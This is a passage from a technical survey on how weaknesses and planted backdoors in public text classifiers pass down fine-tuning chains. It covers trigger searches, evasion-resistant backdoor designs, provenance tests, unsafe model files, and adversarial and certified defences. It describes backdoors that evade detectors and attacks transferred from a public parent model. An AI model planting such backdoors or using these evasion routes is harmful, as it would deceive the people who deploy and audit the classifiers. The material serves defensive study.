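- During fine-tuning, add the triggers to labelled texts from the task while keeping the correct labels.
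- Before fine-tuning, train the encoder to give a text the same vector with and without the trigger, while keeping the vectors of clean texts close to their old values. This needs no labels.

The first method cut the average attack success rate over the nine tasks from 45 to 11 per cent for NeuBA and from about 90 to 10–11 per cent for POR, the same as for an unpoisoned model. Accuracy on clean inputs did not fall. The comparison with rival defences is less reliable, because the paper reports identical results for two of them on five tasks under two different attacks.

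The second method may be safer for a fine-tuning chain, even though the first often gave slightly lower attack success rates. After the first method, the model labeled triggered texts correctly, but their vectors still formed separate clusters. The trigger still affects the encoder, so a later user who trains a new head on clean data might bring back some of the backdoor. After the second method, the vectors of clean and triggered texts mixed completely.

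The researchers also designed attacks to evade Patronus. The most successful attack gave different triggers similar vectors, which made them harder to tell apart. Patronus still found about 92 per cent of these triggers overall, and retraining reduced the attack's success to normal levels. A backdoor that targets one label, like those of Kurita and colleagues, may not push all triggered texts to a single vector, so the search might miss it.

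A backdoor triggered by text length has no trigger word for a defence to find. Wen and colleagues tested theirs against ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence less natural. Even at ONION's strictest setting, 90.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the few that failed did so because the deletions had made the text too short. They suggest checking more directly by writing texts with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for a sudden change in the model's answers.

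## How far one public checkpoint spreads, and how little is known of its origin

A flaw in a published classifier, planted or not, can do more harm if many people use the model or build on it. Qin and colleagues counted downloads and direct descendants for the 45,688 text classifiers they found on Hugging Face in January 2024. Over one month, the top 20 models accounted for 86.10 per cent of downloads (about 73 million out of 85 million), and the top 46 for 94.85 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the classifiers had no downloads.

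Far fewer people had published new classifiers built on these models. Only 455 classifiers, about 1 per cent, had another classifier built on them. The table shows the seven with the most direct descendants.

| Upstream model | Direct descendants | Downloads in one month |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, English sentiment | 137 | 6,849,685 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets (latest version) | 45 | 8,622,648 |
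| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets (earlier version) | 38 | 1,744,622 |
| Multilingual BERT, sentiment of product reviews | 33 | 1,552,518 |
| MiniLM | 32 | 12,363 |
| FinBERT, financial sentiment | 26 | 1,368,118 |
| RoBERTa-large, whether one sentence follows from another | 23 | 95,071 |

The DistilBERT model's 137 descendants make up 10.75 per cent of all the pairs in which a classifier was the upstream model. The total number of such pairs is therefore

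137 / 0.1075 ≈ 1,274

Only about 2.8 per cent of the 45,688 classifiers had another classifier as their known upstream model. This figure is slightly too high because it includes the descendants of MiniLM, a general encoder mislabelled on the site. Consistent with this low share, 96.48 per cent of the chains that Qin and colleagues built had two models, usually a general encoder and a classifier. Another 3.40 per cent had three, and about 35 chains had four or more.

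The upstream–downstream pairs that Qin and colleagues attacked thus belong to a small minority of chains. A weakness in a general encoder such as BERT could spread to far more classifiers than a weakness in any finished classifier. A flaw in the DistilBERT sentiment model would affect many more people through direct use than through its published descendants, because few classifiers of any kind have more than 30 downloads a month.

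Both counts measure exposure only roughly. Download counts overstate it because many downloads are automatic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests keep downloading an old model that hardly anyone uses. The count of descendants is too low, since it misses every classifier that a company keeps on its own servers, like the bank's f2.

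### Lineages in 2025

Later studies cover far more models, but of every type, so they are only indirect evidence about text classifiers. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the recorded relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. For 191,072 models, the publisher had recorded which model it was fine-tuned from. Of these, 40,922 (21 per cent) also had a recorded grandparent and 10,965 (5.7 per cent) a recorded great-grandparent. Some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations when other forms of derivation, such as compressed copies, were included.

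These lineages are much longer than one would expect from the census of classifiers. But text generation was the most common task in the data, and developers of generative models often fine-tune a model that someone has already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The figures therefore don't show that chains of classifiers have grown longer since January 2024.

A typical family is wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues describe one that began with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and had 147 members. The original had 18 children, 13 of them compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned models, had children of their own.

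Some families are enormous. The data contain 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, that is, models fine-tuned from the same parent. Since each pair has two members, the average number of siblings per fine-tuned model is

2 × 119,795,843 / 191,072 ≈ 1,254

A few very popular parents account for most of this average, so a typical model may have far fewer siblings. Still, the average shows how many models could share a weakness if fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

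Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion model downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Text classifiers and models that turn text into vectors accounted for 75.2 per cent of downloads up to the end of 2022 but 22.9 per cent in 2025. Their share may have fallen because other types of model grew faster, rather than because fewer people use them.

In some of their analyses of market power, Longpre and colleagues count a download of a model such as f2 towards the model it came from as well. This method, which they call recursive attribution, is also useful for measuring exposure to f1's weaknesses, because anyone who downloads f2 receives a slightly altered copy of f1's encoder. But the method works only if somebody knows that f2 came from f1. Hugging Face's own records often lacked this information, so Longpre and colleagues hired people to trace the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded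 models.

### How lineage is recorded, and lost

When a developer publishes a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, they can name its parent in the metadata, a short structured list that accompanies the files. The resulting tag starts with "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's identifier, which consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. Similar tags mark compressed copies, merged models and adapters. A program can use these tags to trace a model back through its ancestors and to collect every model that names a given parent.

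The field is optional, and most developers in Qin and colleagues' census left it blank. When it was blank, the researchers looked for the parent's name in the model card, where the publisher describes how they made the model and how to use it. This brought the share of classifiers with an identified origin to 64.66 per cent. But Laufer and colleagues found a card for only 67 per cent of the 1.86 million models.

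Cards also tend to get shorter along a lineage. When a recorded parent and child both had cards, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Training software can't supply details such as known weaknesses, but it may document lineage more reliably than a person, who may forget to mention the starting checkpoint, because it has a record of which one was used.

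A record of a model's parent may not be enough to identify the weights its developer started from. The name "FinBERT" fits at least two models, which is probably how an unrelated pair entered Qin and colleagues' attack experiments. Even an exact identifier doesn't show which version of the parent the developer used, because a publisher can upload new weights under the same name. If the publisher of f1 repairs a flaw, a descendant's tag doesn't show whether its developer downloaded f1 before or after the repair.

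The longer the chain, the harder it is to trace a model back to its origin. Suppose that each link has a 65 per cent chance of being identifiable, roughly the share in the census, and that links go missing independently. The chance of tracing f2 back to f0, which takes two links, is then 42 per cent (0.65²). For f3, it falls to 27 per cent (0.65³). Missing links also hide descendants from publishers earlier in the chain. If f2's developer names no parent, the publisher of f1 cannot trace f2 or anything built on it.

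### No list of affected models

A publisher who discovers a flaw in f1 can add a warning to its card, but the bank that built f2 will probably never look at f1's page again. The publisher can also search the site for models that name f1 as their parent, but has no complete list of descendants and no routine way to reach those models' users.

Software developers have a better system, in which each package declares which others it needs. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) maps 13,486 packages used to build and run language models. It links them through 28,704 declared dependencies to calculate how far a security flaw reaches. Critical flaws affected an average of 142 packages at the second layer of a dependency tree and 238 at the third. Flaws in a single package, Hugging Face's Transformers library, could affect more than 1,300 others.

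Tools such as pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot use these declarations to warn developers about packages with known flaws. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that comparable tools for models either don't exist or are still immature. A developer whose program loads a model that a security company has already flagged gets no warning.

Better warnings would solve only part of the problem. A program that depends on a package can usually get the repaired version through an update, but repairing f1 doesn't change f2, which contains its own altered copy of f1's weights. The bank would have to fine-tune again from the repaired f1, test the result and replace f2. Anyone who had built on f2 would then have to do the same.

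### Where 16,977 flagged models went

Nguyen and colleagues tried to trace the spread of 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged for security problems by January 2026. They searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub, in the metadata of other models, and in Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
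|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| As the base of another model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running. The count of 419 derived models likewise includes only those whose publishers named a parent.

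Four of the 136 base models account for 206 of the 419 descendants. The largest family, with 100 models, comes from YOLO11, which detects objects in images. The smallest of these four families comes from lxyuan/distilbert-student, a classifier that labels the sentiment of text in several languages. The classifier has had more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 projects on GitHub and 82 Spaces. Developers have fine-tuned it into 24 models, whose 11,925 downloads are about half the total for all 419 descendants.

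Protect AI flagged this classifier because its weights are in a file format that can run code when a program loads the file. Nguyen and colleagues do not report that anyone has exploited this. Of the classifier's 24 descendants, only four had moved to a safer format, and most had never been scanned.

Of the 419 descendants, 43 (10 per cent) also carried a flag. Across Hugging Face the proportion is probably nearer 1 per cent, judging by Protect AI's scans of about 1.4 million collections of model files up to April 2025. The descendants' rate may be higher because their developers saved them with the same older software, or copied extra program code along with the model. An unsafe file doesn't pass from parent to child in the way that weights do. When a developer fine-tunes f1, the program loads f1's weights into memory, trains them, and normally writes a new file for f2, so code hidden in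 f1's file can attack the developer's computer but doesn't usually end up in f2's file.

### What a scanner can find

Most of the flags concern pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including ones that delete files or send them elsewhere. A scanner can read the instructions without running them and look for suspicious calls, although attackers have found ways to disguise them. Safetensors, a format Hugging Face developed in 2022, avoids this danger because it stores the weights without instructions to run.

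Other flags concern operations inside the model that could do harm while it runs, or structural backdoors, which are changes to the model's structure that make it respond to a hidden trigger. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at how Python programs used 289 of the flagged models. Of these, 237 had a flag for unsafe loading and 59 had one for unsafe operations (some had both), while none had one for a structural backdoor.

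The researchers identified 554 places where a program loaded one of these models in a way that could expose the program to the flagged danger. In 553 of them, the program used a function that had no safeguard, left the safeguard out or switched it off. That figure probably overstates the danger, because leaving out a setting is harmless if the installed version of the software has a safe default. But the researchers found no recurring code pattern that checked a model's origin or compared its files with a known fingerprint. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed the program to run code supplied by the model's publisher.

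These scans don't detect adversarial weakness. Converting a classifier from pickle to safetensors leaves every weight the same, so TextFooler would find the same damaging synonyms before and after. A backdoor that an attacker has trained into the weights would also survive the conversion. A clean scan on a model's page means that the file is probably safe to open, but somebody has to run the classifier on altered texts to find out how it responds to them.

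### Inferring a model's base from its answers

When the record is missing, a provenance test can sometimes recover a model's origin from its behaviour. It relies on the fact that fine-tuned models keep some of their parent's peculiarities. For a classifier, the test has three steps:

1. Choose texts on which the suspected parent gives distinctive answers, often close to the boundary between two labels, where separately trained models tend to disagree.
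2. Send the same texts to the model of unknown origin.
3. Calculate the share of texts to which both models give the same label.

Suppose a tester has 40 such texts and two possible labels, and that an unrelated model agrees with the suspected parent 50 per cent of the time and a descendant 85 per cent (both rates are invented). If the tester requires at least 28 matches, an unrelated model passes less than 1 per cent of the time and a descendant more than 99 per cent. Ordinary reviews would work much less well, because two unrelated sentiment classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82 per cent of them.

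Comparison is easiest when a classifier keeps its parent's labels. If the bank's f2 sorts reports into four topics while f1 sorted reviews by sentiment, their answers can't be compared directly. The tester could look for texts on which small edits change both models' answers, but this evidence is less direct and would need separate validation.

Published methods for classifiers include IPGuard, which tests a classifier on texts or images near the boundary between labels, and ADV-TRA, which follows a series of small changes across that boundary. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) extends the idea to generative models by using multiple-choice questions, which reduce free-form answers to a few options that can be compared. It repeats each question several times with the options in a different order, to separate a preference for an answer from a bias toward a position, such as option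 A.

The choice of questions matters a lot. The researchers keep questions that the source model consistently and confidently gets wrong, with an answer that unrelated models rarely give. Correct answers are less useful because any capable model might give them. In one example, they compared Qwen-2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version and with an unrelated model. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the instruction-tuned version matched Qwen-2.5-7B's answer 32 times and the unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

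In a test on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly matched 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. In another test, which varied how the models were deployed, it identified 93.5 per cent at the same rate of false matches. These figures are for generative models, and accuracy could be quite different for text classifiers after several rounds of fine-tuning.

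Even a 1 per cent false-match rate is a problem for somebody who doesn't know where a model came from. If a test with Stemma's accuracy existed for classifiers, running it against all 455 upstream classifiers in the census would produce about 4.5 false matches on average and find the true parent 88 per cent of the time. Ranking the candidates by score would help, but the test would be more reliable for checking one suspected parent than for searching a large collection. A match also wouldn't show which model came first or how many rounds of fine-tuning separate them.

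Stemma also assumes that the provider of the tested model isn't trying to evade the test. A provider who recognised the questions could change the answers to them without changing the rest of the service.

### Comparing the weights

If both models are public, comparing their weights is often simpler. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embeddings of rare words, so a descendant should have almost the same embeddings as its parent for hundreds of them. Two encoders that different groups trained from separate random starting points should have different embeddings for these words, even if they use the same tokenizer. For FinBERT-ESG, this comparison should show which of the two FinBERT models is the closer relative, and therefore whether one of the ten published pairs was a real pair.

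This method can't link a small model to a larger one that it was trained from scratch to imitate, because the two share no weights. A developer can also hide a model's origin by reordering the encoder's internal units consistently throughout the network. This moves the weights to new positions without changing the classifier's answers, although a more careful comparison could match the units up again.

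### The same knowledge in an attacker's hands

A provenance test helps attackers as well as users, because both benefit from knowing which public model a classifier came from. Adversarial texts made on a model related to the bank's private classifier probably fool it more often than texts made on an unrelated model. If 40 queries are enough to tell whether a classifier descends from a given encoder, checking five popular encoders would take about 200, far fewer than the 112,000 that He and colleagues used to copy a private classifier.

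The attacker may not need a test, because most classifiers descend directly from a few well-known encoders, and the ten most reused classifiers account for 31 per cent of the pairs in which one classifier is built on another. The attacker could reasonably start by trying texts made on each of these. The bank could refuse to reveal which model it started from, but this gives only weak protection against an attacker who can send queries. It would also keep the bank's customers and auditors from finding out when a flaw in that model becomes known.

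### Signed models and signed lineage

A digital signature could make the records more trustworthy. The publisher's software computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight. A user's software recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. If they match, the files are the ones the publisher signed.

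Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal to sign models and attach statements about their origin, but report that developers still have no standard way to tie a model's name to a verified hash. As a partial substitute, Hugging Face's documentation recommends requesting a specific version of a model by its identifier, so that a later upload can't silently replace it. It also advises developers to use trusted sources and review a model's code before running it, but all of these steps are optional.

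For a fine-tuning chain, the most useful signed statement would contain the hashes of f1 and f2 and declare that the developer made f2 from f1. A program could then trace every declared descendant of an exact version of f1, even if somebody had renamed it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend combining such records with machine-readable lists of known flaws, so that a warning about f1 could reach f2 and the applications that use it. They consider an "AI bill of materials", a structured list of what went into a model, a natural place for this information, but think the existing versions are immature.

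A signature doesn't make the publisher's statement true. A developer who mistakes one FinBERT for another will sign a statement that names the wrong parent, and the publisher of a backdoored model can sign that model too. Comparing the weights would catch many honest mistakes, and a hub could do this automatically when a developer uploads a model and names its parent. The same comparison could suggest likely parents for the many older classifiers whose developers never recorded one.

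## How to test and harden a reused classifier

Once the bank knows which public model its classifier came from, it can measure how far the two share weaknesses. It needs f1, f2 and a control, which is a classifier that the bank trains on the same data as f2 but from a different public encoder. The test has five steps:

1. Measure the clean accuracy of all three models on the same texts, and keep the texts that all three label correctly.
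2. Attack f1 on those texts, and save the altered versions that fool it.
3. Replay the altered texts on f2 without changing them.
4. Replay them on the control.
5. Attack f2 directly with a new search.

The control should match f2 as closely as possible in size, tokenizer and clean accuracy, so that it shows how often the texts would fool a similar classifier with no link to f1. If f1's developer trained it on film reviews before the bank trained it on financial news, the control should be trained on both in the same order. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of training on film reviews.

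When f1 and f2 have different labels, the bank can freeze f1's encoder, train a new head on its own labels, and attack that classifier in step 2.

### Ninety texts out of 200

Suppose the attack on f1 produces 200 altered texts whose originals f2 and the control both labelled correctly. Of these altered texts, 90 (45 per cent) fool f2 and 50 (25 per cent) fool the control, so shared ancestry accounts for about 20 percentage points. Without the control, the bank might have attributed all 45 points to f1.

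Both models receive the same texts, so the sampling error depends on how often they disagree. If b texts fool only f2, c texts fool only the control, and there are n texts in all, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If 35 texts fool both models, b is 55 and c is 15. The standard error is √(70 − 8)/200, or 3.9 points. The 95 per cent margin is about twice that, so the true difference probably lies between 12 and 28 points.

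That margin covers only the uncertainty from the choice of texts. Another control might be more or less fragile, so two or three controls from different encoders are worth training. If two more controls gave 20 and 34 per cent, the estimate for shared ancestry would range from 11 to 25 points.

The direct attack in step 5 measures f2's total exposure from all sources. To look for weaknesses that fine-tuning added, the bank can replay the resulting texts on f1. Texts that fool f2 but not f1 may reveal new weaknesses, or they may have come close to fooling f1 too. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so its texts often lie just past f2's boundary and may fall just short of f1's. This stopping rule also lowers the replay rates in steps 3 and 4. The test is fairer if the search continues until the wrong label has a score of, say, 0.9.

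The results also help the bank decide what to change. If f2 does much worse than the controls in the replay, a different encoder or training against texts made on f1 might help. If the replay rates are similar but the direct attack still succeeds often, the cause is more likely the task data or the last round of fine-tuning, so a new encoder would probably make little difference.

### Weak attacks and altered meanings

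A low attack success rate (ASR) may only mean that the attacker gave up early. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that success rose smoothly with the computing spent on an attack. They fitted trend lines of the form

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

where ρ is the ASR, κ is the computing spent, and a and b are constants for a given model and attack. If a is 0.5, an attack that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would succeed about 34 per cent of the time with 100 times the computing. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the search budget, and the bank should try at least one much larger budget to see whether the rate is still rising.

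In the replay test, a weak attack on f1 probably makes inherited vulnerability harder to detect. The attack succeeds only on the easiest texts, and altered versions of those texts tend to fool unrelated classifiers too, so the rates for f2 and the control move closer together.

An overconfident classifier can defeat an attack's search without being robust. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, call this an "illusion of robustness", a term from earlier research. TextFooler relies on the correct label's score falling when it removes a word. Suppose a two-label classifier's raw output for the correct label is 20 higher than for the other label, and deleting a word cuts this margin to 18. In 32-bit arithmetic both scores round to exactly 1, so deleting the word appears to have no effect. Dividing the raw outputs by 10 before the attack changes the scores to 0.88 and 0.86 without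 changing any label, and the search can proceed.

Edits that change a text's meaning cause the opposite error, since a model may be right to change its answer. Suppose that 20 of the 200 altered texts changed their correct label, and that both f2 and the control changed their answers to match. Removing those texts lowers the replay rates to 39 and 17 per cent but leaves a difference of 22 points, so the difference changes less than either rate. The direct attack has no control comparison to reduce this error.

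An attack can easily change the correct answer as well as the classifier's output, as an example from Howe and colleagues shows. The classifier had to choose the more harmless of two conversations, and the attack added "They say you're too moronic" after the second. A human judge might reasonably change their answer too. The researchers checked a random sample of altered texts by hand, and the bank should do the same, preferably with judges who don't know which version is the original.

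### Attacking a finished classifier and training on the results

RIFT and ROSE change how the last round of fine-tuning updates the weights. A more direct method is to finish fine-tuning the classifier, then repeatedly attack it and train it on the altered texts. Howe and colleagues did this for tasks that included detecting spam and judging film reviews. They built their classifiers from two families of generative language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

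The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to replace them, one at a time, with tokens that raise the model's error. The added text is usually gibberish. For example, the words added to one legitimate e-mail included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

In each round, the researchers attacked 200 texts and added the results to a pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered. They favoured recent texts and those that caused the largest errors, and they strengthened the attack as training went on.

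On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Five rounds need 1,000 attacked texts, which is practical for a small classifier.

Training BERT against TextFooler helped far less. Jin and colleagues raised its accuracy under attack by only seven points. One likely reason is that GCG always puts its tokens at the end, where a model can learn to discount them, while TextFooler replaces words throughout a review.

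Tests with other attacks support this explanation. The training still helped models of every size against GCG with twice as many search steps and against BEAST, which adds 25 tokens to the end of the text without using the model's gradients. When GCG placed its tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, but some smaller ones gained little. No model size benefited reliably when GCG placed its tokens at the start.

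Training Pythia classifiers against a weak attack that gives texts random endings was a poor substitute for training them against GCG. It cut GCG's success rate from above 95 to below 75 per cent for small models and helped larger ones less.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest, but on spam its success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing in total.

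Attackers also had an advantage in computing power. When the defender of a spam classifier doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker could maintain a 2 per cent success rate by increasing their own by a smaller factor. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest, by extrapolation, that it might eventually reverse. That is of little use to a bank whose classifier is the size of BERT.

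All these results come from attacks that insert tokens, so they don't show how much the same procedure would help against attacks that substitute synonyms. They also come from classifiers tested right after hardening, before any further fine-tuning.

### A benchmark of defences

Wang and Lin compared defences that developers can apply during fine-tuning without a list of synonyms. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are forms of adversarial training that slightly change a text's embeddings instead of rewriting the text. Flooding-X keeps the training error from falling below a set level. Label smoothing lowers the target score for the correct label from 1 to, for example, 0.9. TTSO divides the classifier's raw outputs by a "temperature" of 10 during training, and TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant.

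The table gives results for RoBERTa on SST-2 film reviews. Accuracies are percentages, and training times are multiples of ordinary fine-tuning time.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 7.8 | 31.5 | 1 |
| PGD | 94.3 | 8.8 | 34.2 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.1 | 6.4 | 36.9 | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 95.2 | 9.2 | 37.4 | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 95.0 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 1.2 |
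| Label smoothing | 94.3 | 11.6 | 44.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 94.5 | 23.5 | 52.5 | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 94.7 | 45.6 | 56.8 | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 94.8 | 48.9 | 59.9 | 1.1 |

The slowest methods achieved very little here. PGD took over six times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and gained one point against TextFooler. On a paraphrase-recognition task, it took ten times as long and slightly lowered RoBERTa's accuracy under that attack. Small changes to embeddings apparently don't simulate word replacement well, at least on short texts. On the longer IMDB reviews, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* lists 29 per cent accuracy under TextFooler for a BERT classifier with FreeLB, compared with 10 per cent without a defence.

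TTSO++ seems to offer a great deal for almost nothing. Across BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four tasks, it never lowered clean accuracy by more than about one point. But its advantage over TTSO is hard to explain. It sets the temperature to

T = 10 + 0.5 H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the classifier's scores, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. A change that small is unlikely to account for three points of accuracy under attack, and random variation between training runs may explain the difference.

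The larger gain that both methods share may be partly an illusion of robustness. Dividing the raw outputs by 10 during training can push the model to produce much larger ones. If the finished classifier uses them undivided, its scores will be extreme, which hides the useful edits from TextFooler. Wang and Lin argue instead that high-temperature training corrects overconfidence. They ran both attacks with TextAttack's default settings, which do not rescale the outputs, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

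A developer can find out whether a direct attack is failing for lack of information by rescaling the classifier's outputs and repeating the attack. Another test is to create adversarial texts on an undefended copy and try them on the defended classifier. If these texts succeed more often than the direct attack, the direct attack lacks information, and its attack success rate (ASR) understates how vulnerable the classifier is.

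### Training against the public model

The bank could also prepare for an attacker who works only with the public f1. *TransferBreaker* does this for speech recognition. Nobody appears to have tested the method on text classifiers.

In the simplest version, the attacker looks for a small change δ to a recording x that most raises the public model's error:

δ₁ = the δ within the allowed size that maximises L(f1(x + δ), y)

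Here L is the training loss and y is the correct transcript. The defender trains f2 to transcribe x + δ₁ correctly. Standard adversarial training would instead search for the change to x that most increases f2's loss, and repeat the search as training updates f2's weights.

Training f2 against f1's attacker leaves it more freedom to learn the task than protecting it against every possible change. Suppose f2's loss rises at a rate of 3 in the direction f1's attacker would choose and at a rate of 4 in a direction at right angles to it. Standard adversarial training tries to reduce the steepest slope, √(3² + 4²) = 5. Training against f1 concentrates on the slope of 3 and ignores the slope of 4.

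The full method minimises

L(f2(x), y) + 4 L(f2(x + δ), y) + (2.5/d) ‖h2(x + δ) − h1(x)‖²

where h1 and h2 are the internal vectors of the two models and d is the number of values in each. The first term preserves accuracy on clean recordings, and the second trains f2 on altered ones. The third keeps f2's vector for an altered recording close to the public model's vector for the clean one. For half of the recordings, on average, δ comes from f1 alone. For the rest, the search starts with f1's gradients and gradually gives more weight to f2's, until both count equally.

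The table shows average word error rates over four speech models and three languages. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the number of words in the correct transcript.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean recordings | Attacks made on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4 | 92.6 |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3 | 42.8 |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9 | 27.8 |

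TransferBreaker did better than standard adversarial training on both measures, though it still worsened results on clean recordings by 2.5 points. Fine-tuning for longer was not an adequate substitute. In a separate test, increasing the training data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error under attack by only four or five points, to about 82 per cent.

The protection is weaker against an attacker who knows the method, applies it to f1 with other recordings, and attacks the resulting copy. TransferBreaker's error rates then ranged from 37 to 49 per cent. They were higher, at 49 to 63 per cent, for models trained only against f1, because that training ignores the unrelated directions.

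In a text version, the bank would attack f1 with synonyms and misspellings and add the altered texts, with their correct labels, to its training data. Since f1 never changes, the bank would need to make these texts only once. It might gain less than the speech researchers did, because adversarial texts seem to transfer less reliably than altered recordings. The bank could measure the gain with the replay test. If the training works, f2's replay rate on texts not used in training should fall towards the control's.

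### What a certificate promises

The tests described so far depend on the attacks somebody thought to run. A certified defence instead aims to prove that no allowed substitution can change the label of a given text. The defender fixes a list of allowed synonyms for each word, such as its eight nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, and the proof must cover every combination of these synonyms.

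The growth bound matrix, the method proposed in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization*, works by limiting how steeply a model's outputs can change. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on the slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j, over all permitted inputs. If a substitution changes the coordinates by δⱼ, output i can change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

Suppose a classifier scores "negative" 2.0 higher than "positive", every entry of M is 0.3, and the permitted substitutions change the coordinates by at most 2 in total. Each score can then move by at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the gap stays at 0.8 or more and the label cannot change. The training program adds the entries of M to the loss to encourage scores that vary less with the input, which makes such proofs easier.

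*S-GBT* also limits how fast the slopes themselves change, and adds a second term to the bound:

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

where T limits the second derivatives. The paper presents this as a tighter guarantee, but M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first term is enough on its own and the second can only loosen the bound. A second-order term would help if the first term used the actual slope at the text in question, which may be much smaller than the maximum. Penalising T during training could still make a model more robust in practice.

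The accuracies that the two papers call "certified" appear to come from attacks, not proofs. For a recurrent network on IMDB reviews, the first paper claims 84.3 per cent. This is the network's accuracy under one search attack, PSO, and its accuracy under PWWS was only 76.8 per cent. *S-GBT* claims 90.7 per cent on questions from Yahoo, 23.4 points above the earlier method. That puts the earlier method at 67.3 per cent, which matches its published accuracy under PSO for a convolutional network. But *S-GBT* counts only texts that the model first labelled correctly, and the 67.3 per cent seems to cover all texts. Dividing it by that network's clean accuracy gives

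67.3 / 72.8 ≈ 92.4 per cent

so on the same count the older method may be slightly better.

Neither method yet certifies a classifier such as f2. The papers derive their bounds for recurrent and convolutional networks, and the first paper also derives one for S4, a newer type. In the tests that combine BERT with these networks, BERT supplies the input vectors and the bound covers only the layers after it. Replacing one word can change BERT's vectors for the whole sentence, and the bound does not limit the size of that change.

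Even a valid certificate for f1 would not carry over to f2. Fine-tuning changes the weights used to calculate M. If it raised the entries in the example from 0.3 to 0.6, each score could move by 1.2, enough to close a gap of 2.0. Fine-tuning can also shift the embeddings, so the same synonym causes a larger δ, and a new head changes the gap. The bank would have to recalculate the bounds for f2 and apply them to its own texts. It could keep penalising M during fine-tuning to improve the chance that the new certificate holds.

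### What each check can and cannot detect

The bank needs new tests after any further fine-tuning, because the results apply only to the weights it tested. The table includes the searches for backdoors and unsafe files, which look for different problems than the attacks do.

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Poor performance on ordinary texts | Weaknesses that appear only after an edit, and backdoors |
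| Replay from f1, with a control | Weaknesses that f2 shares with f1 beyond those common to the task | Weaknesses that fine-tuning added |
| Direct attack on f2 | Exposure to that attack at that search budget | Where the weakness came from, or what a stronger or different attack would do |
| An attack not used in training | Hardening that works only against the familiar attack | Weaknesses to attacks that nobody has tried |
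| Certificate for f2 | Texts whose label no listed synonyms can change | Failures under misspellings, insertions, paraphrases or unlisted synonyms |
| Trigger search | Planted words that pull many texts to one vector | Triggers without a fixed word, such as text length |
| File scan and signature | Known kinds of unsafe code, and files changed after signing | Anything harmful in the weights that the publisher signed |
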